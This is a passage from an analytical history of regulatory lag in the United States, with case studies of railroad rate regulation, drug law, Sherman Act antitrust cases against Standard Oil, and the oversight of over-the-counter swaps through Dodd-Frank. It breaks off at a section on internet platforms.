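The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 let the Commission suspend a rate increase while it investigated, and required the railroad to prove that the increase was reasonable. Congress also deleted the phrase about similar circumstances on which the Troy decision had rested.

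| | 1887 Act, as the courts read it | From 1906 | From 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rate after a successful complaint | The railroad | The Commission, up to a maximum | The Commission, up to a maximum |
| Who must go to court over an order | The Commission | The railroad | The railroad |
| What happens to a rate increase | Takes effect after 10 days' notice | Takes effect after 30 days' notice | The Commission can suspend it |
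| Charging more for a shorter haul | Often lawful where the longer haul faces competition | Unchanged | Needs the Commission's permission |

The Hepburn Act gave the Commission effective powers in 1906, the missing fourth date for American railroads. This was about nineteen and a half years after the 1887 act was passed. Adding that implementation lag to a recognition lag of about 12 years and a decision lag of about 20 gives a total of roughly 51 years from the mid-1850s. A stricter count would run to 1910, when the Commission could stop a rate increase before shippers paid it, and would make the implementation lag 23 years.

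### Did publicity restrain the railroads?

The Commission was active before 1906. Brewer listed the powers it still had in 1897, which included the power to investigate railroads, demand information and make sure the railroads published their rates. Thomas Cooley, its first chairman, thought that enforcing publication and the bans on favoritism would be enough to push rates toward a reasonable level. A merchant who could see what his competitors paid was in a better position to complain, and a company might lower a rate to avoid a public hearing.

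The best evidence that this could work comes from the states. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, argues that compliance with purely advisory commissions was hardly voluntary. It quotes a Senate committee's view that railroads in Massachusetts obeyed their commission out of self-interest. But the Massachusetts legislature could pass a binding law if railroads ignored the commission's advice. A railroad that defied the federal Commission had less to fear from Congress, which had taken thirteen years to pass the 1887 Act.

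Long-haul rates rose after 1887, as they would have if railroads at first obeyed the short-haul rule. The effect probably weakened as companies learned what the courts would let them do. In December 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president that the Commission was useful because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Publicity did little to stop secret rebates. It may have moderated some published rates, but it could not stop a railroad willing to go to court.

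The Commission's later critics complained of the opposite problem. McCraw's review of research on regulatory commissions, *Regulation in America* (1975), describes Albro Martin's argument that the Commission's decisions after 1906 deprived the railroads of capital and led to their decline. McCraw objects that competition from trucks, cars and aircraft mattered much more. Both men assume that the Commission could by then control railroad rates.

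### Food and drugs: another weak start

Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act on 30 June 1906, the day after the Hepburn Act. It banned the sale of adulterated or mislabeled food and drugs across state lines. The Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), enforced it. Companies could sell medicines without prior approval, so officials had to find a bad product already on the market and take it or its maker to court.

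The Supreme Court narrowed this law too. In 1911, in a case against a seller of a supposed cancer cure, it held that the ban on false labels covered a drug's identity and ingredients but not false claims that it cured a disease. Congress banned false cure claims the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

In 1937 the Massengill company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison. It did not test whether the mixture was safe, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died. FDA inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it had none. A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been before Congress since 1933, and the deaths strengthened it and sped its passage.

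Under the Act of June 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. It could start selling the drug after 60 days if the FDA did not object. The FDA gained this power 32 years after the first federal drug law, a considerably longer lag than the railroad commission's.

In September 1960 the Richardson-Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and kept the application from taking effect. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. The company never got permission to sell it, but had already given doctors more than two million tablets to try on patients, a practice the 1938 Act barely restricted. In October 1962 Congress tightened control of drug trials and required companies to prove that a drug was effective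 as well as safe. The FDA now had to approve each new drug before sale, whereas previously an application took effect if the agency did not object in time.

The FDA was therefore not a weak agency in 1960, and the 1962 law extended powers it had just used to keep a dangerous drug off the market. The similarity with the railroads is in the period before 1938.

### Why some agencies start strong

The SEC and the Federal Radio Commission had effective powers from the start. The biggest difference between them and the ICC is who loses money while a dispute is unresolved.

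Suppose a railroad earns an extra $1,000 a month from a rate that the Commission has condemned. Under the 1887 Act, it could keep charging that rate during four years of hearings and lawsuits. Even if it lost, it would have collected $48,000, minus its legal costs and any damages that shippers recovered. Under the Hepburn Act, the order took effect after 30 days, and each month of delay after that cost the railroad $1,000. Requiring permission before a sale puts still more pressure on a firm, because it earns nothing from the product until it satisfies the regulator, as with new shares after 1933 and new drugs after 1938.

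At the start, staff and money mattered less than binding powers. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had 104 employees in 1890 but could not enforce its orders, while the Federal Radio Commission moved stations to new wavelengths before it had any lawyers or engineers of its own. Staff and money became more important once an agency had binding powers. The ICC grew from 178 employees in 1905 to 527 in 1909, when it had rates to set and accounts to inspect.

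Access to company records affects whether an agency's decisions survive in court. Before 1906 a railroad could surprise the Commission in court with figures it had withheld from the hearing. Standard accounts that the Commission could inspect made this harder. The SEC's solution was simpler, since companies had to hand over their accounts before selling shares.

Even an agency whose orders bind immediately can be weak if judges are skeptical of its reasoning. Carmakers, like railroads after 1906, had to sue to stop a federal rule, but in the 1970s the carmakers often won their challenges to safety standards.

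## Oil and railroad trusts: a general ban without a regulator

In 1890, three years after creating a commission to regulate railroads, Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act, which covered almost any business trading across state lines. The act banned monopolies and agreements in restraint of trade but created no agency to enforce the ban. Government lawyers had to choose which companies to sue, and judges had to decide whether the law covered what each company had done. The Supreme Court did not find a violation until 1897, and it did not order the breakup of Standard Oil, the best-known target, until 1911.

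### How the oil trust worked

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870. According to the government's account, summarized in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911), the group had acquired all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries by 1872 and then used its size to get rebates from the railroads. If two refiners paid $2 to ship a barrel and one got 50 cents back, the other had to make oil 50 cents a barrel more cheaply to keep up. The government claimed that nearly all competitors joined Standard or went out of business, and that the group controlled 90% of the oil industry by 1882. An early history by Gilbert Holland Montague puts its share at 95% in 1878. The company denied any conspiracy and credited its success to good management, which it said had made oil cheaper.

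Competitors could also cooperate through a pool, but *Industrial combinations and trusts* explains that courts would not enforce one, so any member could break its promises. Merging into one company was also difficult because states generally did not let a corporation own stock in other corporations.

Standard's lawyer, Samuel Dodd, found a way around both problems. Under a January 1882 agreement, shareholders in forty companies handed their shares to nine trustees and received certificates in return. The trustees elected every company's directors, collected all the profits and set the dividends, according to the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)*. Legally, each company was still a separate business under its own state's laws, but the trustees ran them all, and no state had authority over the whole group.

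The whiskey and sugar industries formed trusts in 1887. The next year, committees of Congress and the New York Senate investigated the trusts. The New York committee had time to examine only about six of the more than twenty on its list. It called Standard Oil "the original trust" and blamed its success for all the others, according to Ida Tarbell's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*.

### A short law with undefined terms

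Senator John Sherman of Ohio introduced an antitrust bill in 1888, and two colleagues, George Hoar and George Edmunds, later rewrote much of it. The Senate passed it 51 to 1 and the House 242 to 0, and President Benjamin Harrison signed it on 2 July 1890.

The Act had only eight sections. The first banned every contract, combination "in the form of trust or otherwise", or conspiracy that restrained trade among the states or with foreign countries. The second made it a crime to monopolize any part of that trade, or to try. Violators faced up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $5,000, which was trivial for a company the size of Standard. Federal prosecutors could also ask a court to stop a violation, and anyone whose business was harmed by a violation could sue for three times the damage.

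Congress did not define a trust, a monopoly or a restraint of trade. Such broad terms might cover schemes that nobody had yet invented, but companies could also argue that the law did not apply to what they were doing.

### The first decade

In 1892 the American Sugar Refining Company bought four Philadelphia refineries, which gave it about 98% of American sugar refining. The government sued to undo the purchases. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, enforcement of the Sherman Act depended on Attorney General Richard Olney, the former railroad lawyer who had found a weak railroad commission useful. According to Gordon's *Knight Company, E. C., United States v. 156 U.S. 1 (1895)*, Olney thought the Act rested on a false economic theory.

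In January 1895, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the government in *United States v. E. C. Knight Company*. The majority held that the Sherman Act covered monopolies in interstate trade but not in manufacturing, even if the manufacturer meant to sell its goods in other states. That left state law to govern the sugar company. But New Jersey, which had chartered the company, had been attracting such businesses since 1889 by letting its corporations own stock in other corporations.

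The government did better against railroads. In 1889 a group of western lines agreed to set their freight rates together. They argued in court that their rates were reasonable and that the Interstate Commerce Act already governed them. Two lower courts upheld the agreement, but in March 1897 the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association*. The majority took the word "every" in the Sherman Act literally, so even an agreement on reasonable rates was illegal.

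By 1899 the Court had made clear that manufacturers could not fix prices together either, as Winerman (2003) explains in *The Origins of the FTC*. It was still uncertain whether they could merge. Mergers eliminated no more than 69 American firms a year in the three years before 1898, but 1,208 in 1899. The merger wave lasted until 1902 and produced at least 42 companies that each controlled more than 70% of an industry.

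The Sherman Act did not stop these mergers, and the case law may have encouraged them, since competitors who could no longer agree on a price could still become one company. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the economy was also recovering and the stock market was rising in those years, which made new shares easy to sell.

### Northern Securities and the Standard Oil suit

Theodore Roosevelt became president in September 1901. In February 1903 Congress gave him a Bureau of Corporations, which could investigate companies but not give them orders. Later that month it approved the first funding specifically for antitrust enforcement, more than twelve years after passing the Act. The Bureau's investigations relied partly on cooperation. EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes informal agreements under which large firms opened their records and the Bureau allowed mergers it considered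 good for the public.

Roosevelt's administration had already sued the Northern Securities Company, a holding company (one that exists mainly to own shares in others). J.P. Morgan and his partners had set it up in New Jersey in 1901 to hold the shares of two competing railroads, the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific. In March 1904 the Supreme Court upheld an order dissolving it, again by five votes to four, which established that the Sherman Act covered mergers.

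Standard Oil had become a holding company too. In March 1892 Ohio's supreme court declared the company's trust agreement void. The trustees announced that they were dissolving the trust, but they transferred the shares of 64 of its 84 companies to the other 20, which they still controlled. Ohio went back to court in 1897 to enforce the ruling. In 1899 the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey took over the shares of the whole group in exchange for about $97 million of its own stock.

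The federal government sued on 15 November 1906, naming seven men and about seventy companies and partnerships. Collecting the evidence took until March 1909, and it filled 23 volumes. The lower court ruled for the government that year, and the U.S. Supreme Court heard the appeal twice before deciding it on 15 May 1911.

Standard's lawyers argued that *Northern Securities* did not apply because that company had joined two independent railroads. They said the oil companies had belonged to the same people for decades, so putting their shares in one company ended no competition. The Court replied that gathering so much of an industry under one company created a presumption that the company meant to shut others out. In the Court's view, Standard had removed any doubt by, for example, taking control of pipelines and other transport and giving each of its marketing companies a separate district.

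All the justices agreed that Standard had to break up. The New Jersey company had six months to return the shares of its subsidiaries to its own stockholders. The same people therefore owned all the new companies at first, which gave those companies little immediate reason to compete.

### The rule of reason

Chief Justice Edward White used the *Standard Oil* case to change how courts read the Sherman Act. Fourteen years after dissenting in *Trans-Missouri*, he wrote for the majority that the Act banned only unreasonable restraints of trade, a test known as the rule of reason.

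Suppose a baker sells her shop and promises the buyer not to open another on the same street. Her promise restrains trade, but judges had long enforced such promises if they were limited and reasonable, because otherwise nobody would pay much for a shop. An agreement among all the bakers in town on the price of bread would have no such justification. White argued that Congress had used familiar legal terms and must have expected judges to apply them as they had before. A literal ban on every restraint would make many ordinary contracts illegal.

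Justice John Marshall Harlan voted to break up Standard Oil but objected to the Court's new test. He thought the Court was rewriting the law and telling Standard's former subsidiaries that they could restrain trade again if they did so reasonably.

### Why Congress passed two more laws in 1914

Opponents of big business feared that judges would use the rule of reason to excuse monopolies, while companies worried that they could not be sure what a judge would consider reasonable until somebody sued them. The Senate opened an inquiry in 1911 into what changes the law needed. *A Brief History*, an account of the origins of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), credits that inquiry with preparing the way for the laws of 1914.

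President William Howard Taft was content to leave the rule to the courts and predicted that the *Standard Oil* decision would lead other illegal combinations to break up voluntarily. Roosevelt, running against him in 1912, preferred a federal commission that would supervise large companies and, as a last resort, control their prices. Woodrow Wilson, who beat them both, wanted Congress to list the forbidden practices precisely and attach criminal penalties. During the campaign he said he did not want "a smug lot of experts" making decisions for him in Washington.

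The list proved hard to write. According to Winerman, Wilson gave up on a strong version of it in 1914 after meeting his adviser Louis Brandeis and three future commissioners, and supported a stronger commission instead. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 26 September banned "unfair methods of competition" and let a new commission decide which methods were unfair, subject to court review. The Clayton Act followed in October and restricted particular practices, such as buying a competitor's stock, if they might substantially reduce competition. The government therefore did not have to wait for a monopoly to form.

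The FTC opened on 16 March 1915, but it was not a strong agency. Until 1938, if a company disobeyed an order, the commission could only ask a court for an injunction. Winerman and Kovacic write in *Outpost Years for a Start-Up Agency* that commissioners turned over frequently in the agency's first six years, and that antitrust enforcement nearly stopped during the First World War.

### How long the courts took to reach each legal form

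| Legal form | In use from | Ruling against it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil's trust agreement | January 1882 | Ohio Supreme Court, March 1892 | 10 |
| Western railroads' rate agreement | 1889 | *Trans-Missouri*, March 1897 | 8 |
| Holding company under New Jersey law | 1889 | *Northern Securities*, March 1904 | 15 |
| Standard Oil's holding company | January 1899 | *Standard Oil*, May 1911 | 12 |

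Ohio ruled against the Standard Oil trust in 1892, ten years after the trust agreement. New Jersey had already legalized holding companies, so Standard could dissolve the trust and still keep its companies under common control. They remained so until 1911, 29 years after the agreement.

The Clayton Act of 1914 covered purchases of a competitor's stock but not of its factories and other assets, so companies could buy the assets instead. Congress did not close this gap until 1950.

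### Did the general ban save time?

A general ban can reach a new practice without a new statute. For example, the Sherman Act's drafters added "or otherwise" after "trust", and the Court later applied the Act to holding companies without a change in its wording. If the Act had covered only trusts with trustees, Standard could have escaped it by reorganizing. Congress would then have had to pass another law, and it had taken thirteen years of bills to regulate the railroads.

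But the courts took just as long. Almost fourteen years passed between the Act and *Northern Securities*, and most of the great merger wave happened in that time. Lawsuits also put little pressure on companies to change quickly. Like the railroads before 1906, Standard could keep its profits during its case, which lasted four and a half years.

The delay came partly from weak enforcement. The Act's wording was the same in 1904 as in 1895, but by 1904 the government had a president who wanted to sue and money set aside for enforcement. The Supreme Court decided *Northern Securities* less than two and a half years after the company was formed. Still, a more determined prosecutor than Olney might also have lost the sugar case, because eight justices thought the Act didn't cover manufacturing. Railroads were easier targets because they plainly carried interstate commerce.

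Because of the ban, Congress didn't have to pass another law to cover holding companies, but there is little evidence that the ban shortened the total lag. It might have shortened it if Congress had funded enforcement in 1890 and a case had led the Supreme Court to rule on mergers before 1898.

### The four dates for American trusts

- *Start of wide use*: about 1880, when Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining.
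- *First official notice*: 1888, when New York and Congress investigated the trusts.
- *Enactment*: 2 July 1890.
- *Effective powers*: March 1904, when the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of a holding company.

The total lag was about 24 years: eight years of recognition lag, two of decision lag and almost 14 of implementation lag. A New York committee had already looked into Standard's rebates in 1879, but it was investigating the railroads. Dating recognition to 1879 would eliminate the recognition lag and make the decision lag about 11 years.

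The last date is harder to choose because there was no regulator. Courts could in principle issue binding orders from 1890, and they did so against a railroad cartel in 1897, but until 1904 it was unclear whether such orders could apply to mergers. The FTC's opening in 1915, which would make the total 35 years, is a poor choice because courts were already breaking up holding companies by then and the new commission still needed them to enforce its orders.

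## Over-the-counter derivatives: oversight proposed, refused and then delayed

In May 1998 an American regulator asked whether a fast-growing market in private financial contracts called swaps needed new rules. Congress stopped the agency from writing any, and in December 2000 it passed a law that put most swaps outside the agency's authority. The Sherman Act, by contrast, had at least given prosecutors a ban they could try to enforce against the trusts. Congress reversed its decision on swaps in July 2010, nearly two years after the government had rescued an insurer that could not meet its swap obligations.

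### How two kinds of swap work

An over-the-counter derivative is a contract that two parties agree privately, rather than on an exchange, and whose value depends on another price or event. The most common kind is the swap. Suppose a hospital has borrowed $10 million at a floating interest rate, now 5%, and fears that rates will rise. It signs an interest-rate swap with a bank, agreeing to pay a fixed 5% a year on $10 million and receive the floating rate on the same amount. If the rate rises to 7%, the hospital owes its lender $700,000 a year but receives a net $200,000 from the bank, so its cost stays at $500,000. If the rate falls to 4%, the hospital owes the bank a net $100,000. The hospital and the bank never exchange the $10 million itself. Traders call it the notional amount and use it only to calculate the payments.

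A credit default swap pays out when a borrower defaults. A pension fund with $10 million of a company's bonds might pay a dealer 1% a year, or $100,000, for protection. If the company defaults and the bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the dealer pays the fund the missing $6 million. The swap resembles insurance, except that the buyer doesn't need to own the bonds. Ten speculators could buy the same protection, and the dealer would collect $1 million a year from them and owe them $60 million after a default.

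On a futures exchange, a clearing house takes the other side of every trade. It collects a deposit called margin, settles gains and losses daily, and covers the loss if a member fails. It also keeps a record of what every member owes.

In the swap market, each firm saw only its own contracts. The pension fund's dealer might have bought matching protection from a second firm, which had in turn bought it from an insurer. The dealer would appear to have no risk, but if the insurer failed, the second firm might be unable to pay the dealer, which would then have to cover the $6 million itself. The pension fund could not know that its protection depended on the insurer, and no public body collected the contracts that would have shown it.

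### How swaps grew outside the futures law

In 1974, Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and gave it authority over nearly all derivatives, which had to trade on exchanges the agency regulated. The first large swap came in August 1981, when IBM took over dollar payments for the World Bank in exchange for payments in Swiss francs and German marks.

The CFTC did not apply this law to swaps. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling, 2003) explains that the main dealers were large banks and securities firms, not the futures brokers the CFTC supervised. Bank regulators left the business alone, perhaps because banks with heavy losses on other lending needed the income. Securities firms usually put their swaps in affiliates over which the SEC had very little authority.

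Dealers still faced the risk that a court would decide a swap was really a futures contract. The swap would then be illegal because it had not traded on an exchange, and the losing party could refuse to pay. The CFTC offered some reassurance in 1989. In January 1993, using a power Congress had recently given it, the CFTC exempted swaps between institutions or wealthy individuals if the parties negotiated the terms individually, took account of each other's credit and did not trade on anything like an exchange. It kept its power to pursue fraud and manipulation. By 2000, according to Jickling, the financial swap market met only the condition about who could take part.

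The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned in May 1994 that the sudden failure of a large dealer could spread losses to other dealers and to insured banks. It also found that affiliates of securities firms and insurance companies dealt in derivatives with little or no federal supervision, and urged Congress to put these affiliates under a regulator. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, had just announced a loss of $157 million on two swaps. Members of Congress introduced several bills, but none passed.

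### Brooksley Born's questions

Brooksley Born, who had chaired the CFTC since 1996, reopened the subject on 7 May 1998, when the agency issued a consultation paper, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), to ask whether the 1993 exemption still suited the market. The dealers' trade association, ISDA, had counted $28.7 trillion in notional interest-rate and currency contracts in mid-1997, about two and a half times the total at the end of 1994. The CFTC estimated the contracts' market value at 3% of the notional amount, or about $860 billion. Some swaps had become standardized, firms wanted to set up clearing houses, and congressional auditors had identified 360 substantial losses among users.

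In the paper, the agency asked whether dealers should have to register or hold a minimum amount of capital, and how a clearing house should work. It also invited arguments for looser rules. The agency wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that any new restrictions would not apply to existing contracts.

Treasury secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan and SEC chair Arthur Levitt responded the same day in *Joint Statement* (1998). They expressed "grave concerns", questioned the CFTC's authority and offered to pursue legislation. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes records of a meeting on derivatives that April, shortly before the dispute became public.

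Their legal objection, which the SEC put to Congress, was that the CFTC could add conditions to the exemption only by treating swaps as futures or commodity options. Merely raising the question might encourage parties losing money on existing contracts to challenge them. Born's paper stated that it changed no contract's legal status, but this did not settle the matter for swaps on shares and corporate debt, because a separate law banned most futures on individual securities and the CFTC could not grant exemptions from it. Credit default swaps were therefore among the contracts with the weakest legal protection.

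Born's opponents also feared that the business would leave the country. The Treasury Department quoted ISDA's claim that earlier legal doubts had pushed large parts of American swap trading offshore. Jim Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, thought the CFTC was the wrong agency to raise the issue. InvestmentNews reported that he considered the CFTC, set up mainly for agricultural markets, less expert in finance than the three agencies that opposed it.

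These were good reasons for Congress to clarify the law, and perhaps to choose another regulator, but weaker reasons to have no regulator. On 24 July 1998, Born told Leach's committee that a bill to restrain the CFTC would stop it from acting in a market emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*).

Two months later, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients), needed an emergency rescue. It had started the year with less than $5 billion of its own capital, about $125 billion in assets and over $1 trillion in notional derivatives. Russia defaulted on its debt in August, and the fund's bets lost money at the same time. On 23 September, at a meeting called by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put $3.6 billion into the fund. They feared what would happen if everyone who had traded with it tried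 to sell at once.

A week later, the chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversaw the CFTC, asked the Treasury for a study of derivatives. The Senate Agriculture Committee later gave both the fund's near-collapse and Born's paper as reasons for the request. The CFTC had extended its deadline for comments to 13 October. On 21 October, President Bill Clinton signed a spending law that limited the agency's power to write swap rules until 30 March 1999. Born left office in June 1999.

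### The Act of 2000

The study, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), came from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. The group unanimously recommended excluding most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the futures law. The four could now agree because William Rainer had replaced Born as head of the CFTC.

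The group reasoned that sophisticated parties did not need the same protection as small investors, that nobody could easily manipulate interest rates by trading swaps, and that most dealers already had some federal supervision through their parent companies or affiliates. But it wanted regulators to oversee any clearing house and left open the possibility of more regulation later. It also repeated an earlier call for closer checks on the unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms. Greenspan declined to endorse even that call, though he deferred to the agencies responsible.

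The argument about supervision was the weak one, because it covered only "most" dealers and the General Accounting Office had warned about the others five years earlier.

Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act on 21 December 2000 as part of a spending bill. The Act excluded most swaps between large or wealthy parties from the futures law and kept the SEC from regulating swaps on securities, except to pursue fraud and similar abuses. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made swaps unenforceable. The working group had wanted to leave commodities with finite supplies under the CFTC, but the Act exempted many energy contracts too.

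### AIG's swaps

American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, sold credit default swaps through a financial products unit run largely from London. By 2007 it had promised to cover losses on $79 billion of mortgage-related securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, found that AIG did not have to set aside capital against these promises and that its senior managers did not understand their terms. Insurance Journal (2011) reports from the same inquiry that the law barred state insurance regulators from regulating the swaps and that AIG had chosen a weak federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision.

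Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if the securities lost value or if its own credit rating fell. Mortgage losses pushed down the securities' prices, and buyers of protection demanded billions of dollars in collateral. On 15 September 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, rating agencies downgraded AIG. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. The government's total commitment eventually passed $180 billion.

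Officials made these decisions with little information. According to the Commission, a month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to learn what exposures the firm's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created.

Later that September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, asked the Senate for immediate legislation on credit default swaps. Levitt and Greenspan have since acknowledged that deregulating the swaps contributed to the crisis.

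### From Dodd-Frank to working rules

President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. Its swap provisions adopted most of the ideas in Born's paper. Dealers had to register, hold capital and report their trades to central databases. Standardized swaps had to go through clearing houses and, where possible, trade on regulated platforms. Large financial firms had to exchange margin on other swaps. Congress exempted many ordinary companies that used swaps to reduce their business risks. The CFTC received authority over most swaps, including interest-rate swaps, and the SEC received authority over swaps on single securities or loans.

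The CFTC's new chairman, Gary Gensler, had supported the 2000 Act as a Treasury official. Three weeks before Obama signed the bill, Gensler (2010) said in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* that derivatives had "played a central role" in the crisis.

Congress gave the agencies 360 days to write most of the swap rules, and they missed many of the deadlines. Across the whole Dodd-Frank Act, the law firm Davis Polk counted 279 rulemaking deadlines that had passed by July 2013, of which regulators had missed 172, or 62%.

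| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2011 | Deadline for most swap rules |
| December 2012 | Large dealers begin registering with the CFTC |
| March 2013 | Dealers and active funds must clear standard interest-rate and credit-index swaps |
| February 2014 | The first swaps must trade on regulated platforms |
| September 2016 | The largest dealers must exchange margin on uncleared swaps |
| November 2021 | Dealers in swaps on single securities register with the SEC |
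| September 2022 | The last group of firms must exchange margin on uncleared swaps |

Part of the delay came from dividing the market between two agencies. They had to agree on a definition of "swap" before most other rules could work, and they did not finish it until July 2012. The CFTC had only about 700 employees for a market it had never supervised. Firms also sued, and in September 2012 a federal judge threw out the CFTC's limits on the size of speculative positions. The agency did not adopt a replacement until 2020. Regulators in other countries had to agree on margin rules so that dealers would not move their business elsewhere, and then postponed the last stages, partly because of the pandemic.

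Unlike companies selling new shares after 1933, swap dealers could keep trading while they waited, so they lost nothing when a rule was late.

### Would earlier rules have prevented the crisis?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could not agree on what had caused the crisis. The R Street Institute (2018) describes its January 2011 report as really three reports. The six members appointed by Democrats mainly blamed a lack of government intervention. Three of the four Republican appointees listed many interacting causes, and the fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed the government's housing policy.

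The majority called the 2000 Act "a key turning point". In its view, swaps contributed to the 2008 crisis in three ways. Protection from sellers such as AIG made investors willing to buy risky mortgage securities, which kept money flowing to bad loans. Swaps also let banks create "synthetic" securities, which were bets on mortgages that others owned, so one default could cause several losses. Finally, the unseen network of contracts among large firms spread panic in 2008.

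Lynn Stout, a law professor, made a stronger claim in 2011, that the credit crisis followed directly from the speculation the 2000 Act allowed. For centuries, she argued, courts had refused to enforce a private bet on prices unless one party was protecting itself against a real risk. The Act removed that restraint. The size of the market offers one test of her argument, but the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, did not survey the whole market until 1995, so its figures begin after the 1993 exemption.

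| Date | Nearest event | Notional amount ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| March 1995 | 1994 warning from the General Accounting Office | 47.5 |
| June 1998 | Born's paper | 72 |
| December 1998 | Long-Term Capital Management | 80 |
| June 1999 | Working group report | 81 |
| December 2000 | Commodity Futures Modernization Act | 95 |
| June 2008 | AIG's rescue | 673 |
| June 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | 583 |
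| June 2013 | First mandatory clearing | 693 |
| June 2022 | Last margin phase | 632 |

The market grew by about 12% a year between Born's paper and the 2000 Act, then by about 30% a year until June 2008. This fits Stout's account, but ISDA's narrower count had grown by about 45% a year from the end of 1994 to mid-1997, so swaps could evidently grow very fast under the 1993 exemption. Stout's account is stronger for credit default swaps, which had a weaker legal position before 2000. BIS put these at about $6 trillion at the end of 2004 and $58 trillion three years later, though nobody knows how many dealers the old legal doubts would have stopped.

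*Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, 2011), the three-member dissent, blamed people and institutions for their bad bets, not the instruments they used. Some failed firms had borrowed $34 for every dollar of their own capital, so a 3% fall in the value of their assets could leave them insolvent. The dissenters pointed out that Britain, Spain and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and that federally regulated lenders, not lightly regulated "shadow banks", had made the bad loans there. A cause specific to American regulation could not explain all of this. They also noted that synthetic securities were zero-sum, with a winner for every loser. The arithmetic is correct, but one firm's gain did not help another that had borrowed heavily and lost.

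Wallison went further, arguing in *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011) that the collapse of American mortgages was the only cause of the crisis. The majority replied that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, had followed private lenders into risky loans, and that borrowers on their loans fell behind much less often.

The majority and the three dissenters agreed about AIG more than their votes suggest. Hennessey and colleagues attributed its failure partly to ineffective regulation. They accepted that officials rescued it because they feared its default on swaps would bring down other firms, and they counted the risk of such contagion among the crisis's essential causes. But they denied that other derivatives had contributed meaningfully. In 1998, interest-rate and currency contracts made up 98% of the market Born asked about.

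Her initiative could have prevented AIG's losses only if the CFTC had also gained clear authority over swaps on securities and written rules that reached a unit in London. Mandatory clearing would not have been enough, because clearing houses handle standardized contracts and AIG's were custom-made. A margin or capital rule could have worked. If AIG had been required to set aside 10% of the value of the $79 billion of securities it sold protection on, it would have tied up almost $8 billion, and it would probably have sold much less. AIG would still have had trouble in 2008, because it also lost billions by investing directly in mortgage securities.

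So earlier oversight of swaps would probably have made AIG's rescue smaller and given officials better records of who owed what. It would not have stopped the housing boom or made banks hold more capital against their mortgages, so the United States would most likely have had a serious financial crisis anyway.

### The four dates for American swaps

- *Start of wide use*: 1987, when dealers had nearly $900 billion in swaps outstanding.
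- *First official notice*: May 1994, when the General Accounting Office published its warning.
- *Enactment*: 21 July 2010.
- *Effective powers*: March 2013, when the CFTC could first make firms clear their swaps.

The total lag was about 26 years: seven years of recognition lag, 16 of decision lag and almost three of implementation lag. Counting from the first large swap in 1981 would add about six years. Dealers registered with the CFTC in December 2012, but registration and reporting did not yet limit the risks they could take, just as publishing rates had not been enough to control the railroads.

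The contracts that ruined AIG were swaps on single securities, which the SEC regulates. Dealers in these swaps did not have to register until November 2021, so March 2013 is too early a date for them. Their implementation lag was more than 11 years, and the total lag was about 34.

The decision lag is also unusual because Congress decided twice. From December 2000 until the crisis, the absence of oversight was a deliberate policy. Those years count toward the regulatory lag because no public body could check the dealers, though someone who thinks the policy was reasonable at the time might not call them a lag. After AIG's rescue, Congress took 22 months to pass a law, about half as long as after the crash of 1929. In *Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011) complained that this was too fast, because Congress had not waited for its own commission to explain what went wrong.

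## Internet platforms and crypto exchanges: light rules first, binding duties later

In 1996, Congress gave internet companies broad protection from lawsuits, known as Section 230, which is still in force. In 2000, it excluded most swaps from federal regulation. The European Union also began with light rules for online platforms and crypto exchanges, but has since replaced them with binding duties.

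A law that leaves an industry alone can delay regulation more than inattention does. Supporters of regulation must then win a majority to change the law, while companies only have to block the change. The law may also prevent lawsuits and local rules that would restrain companies in the meantime, as Section 230 did.

### The immunity of 1996

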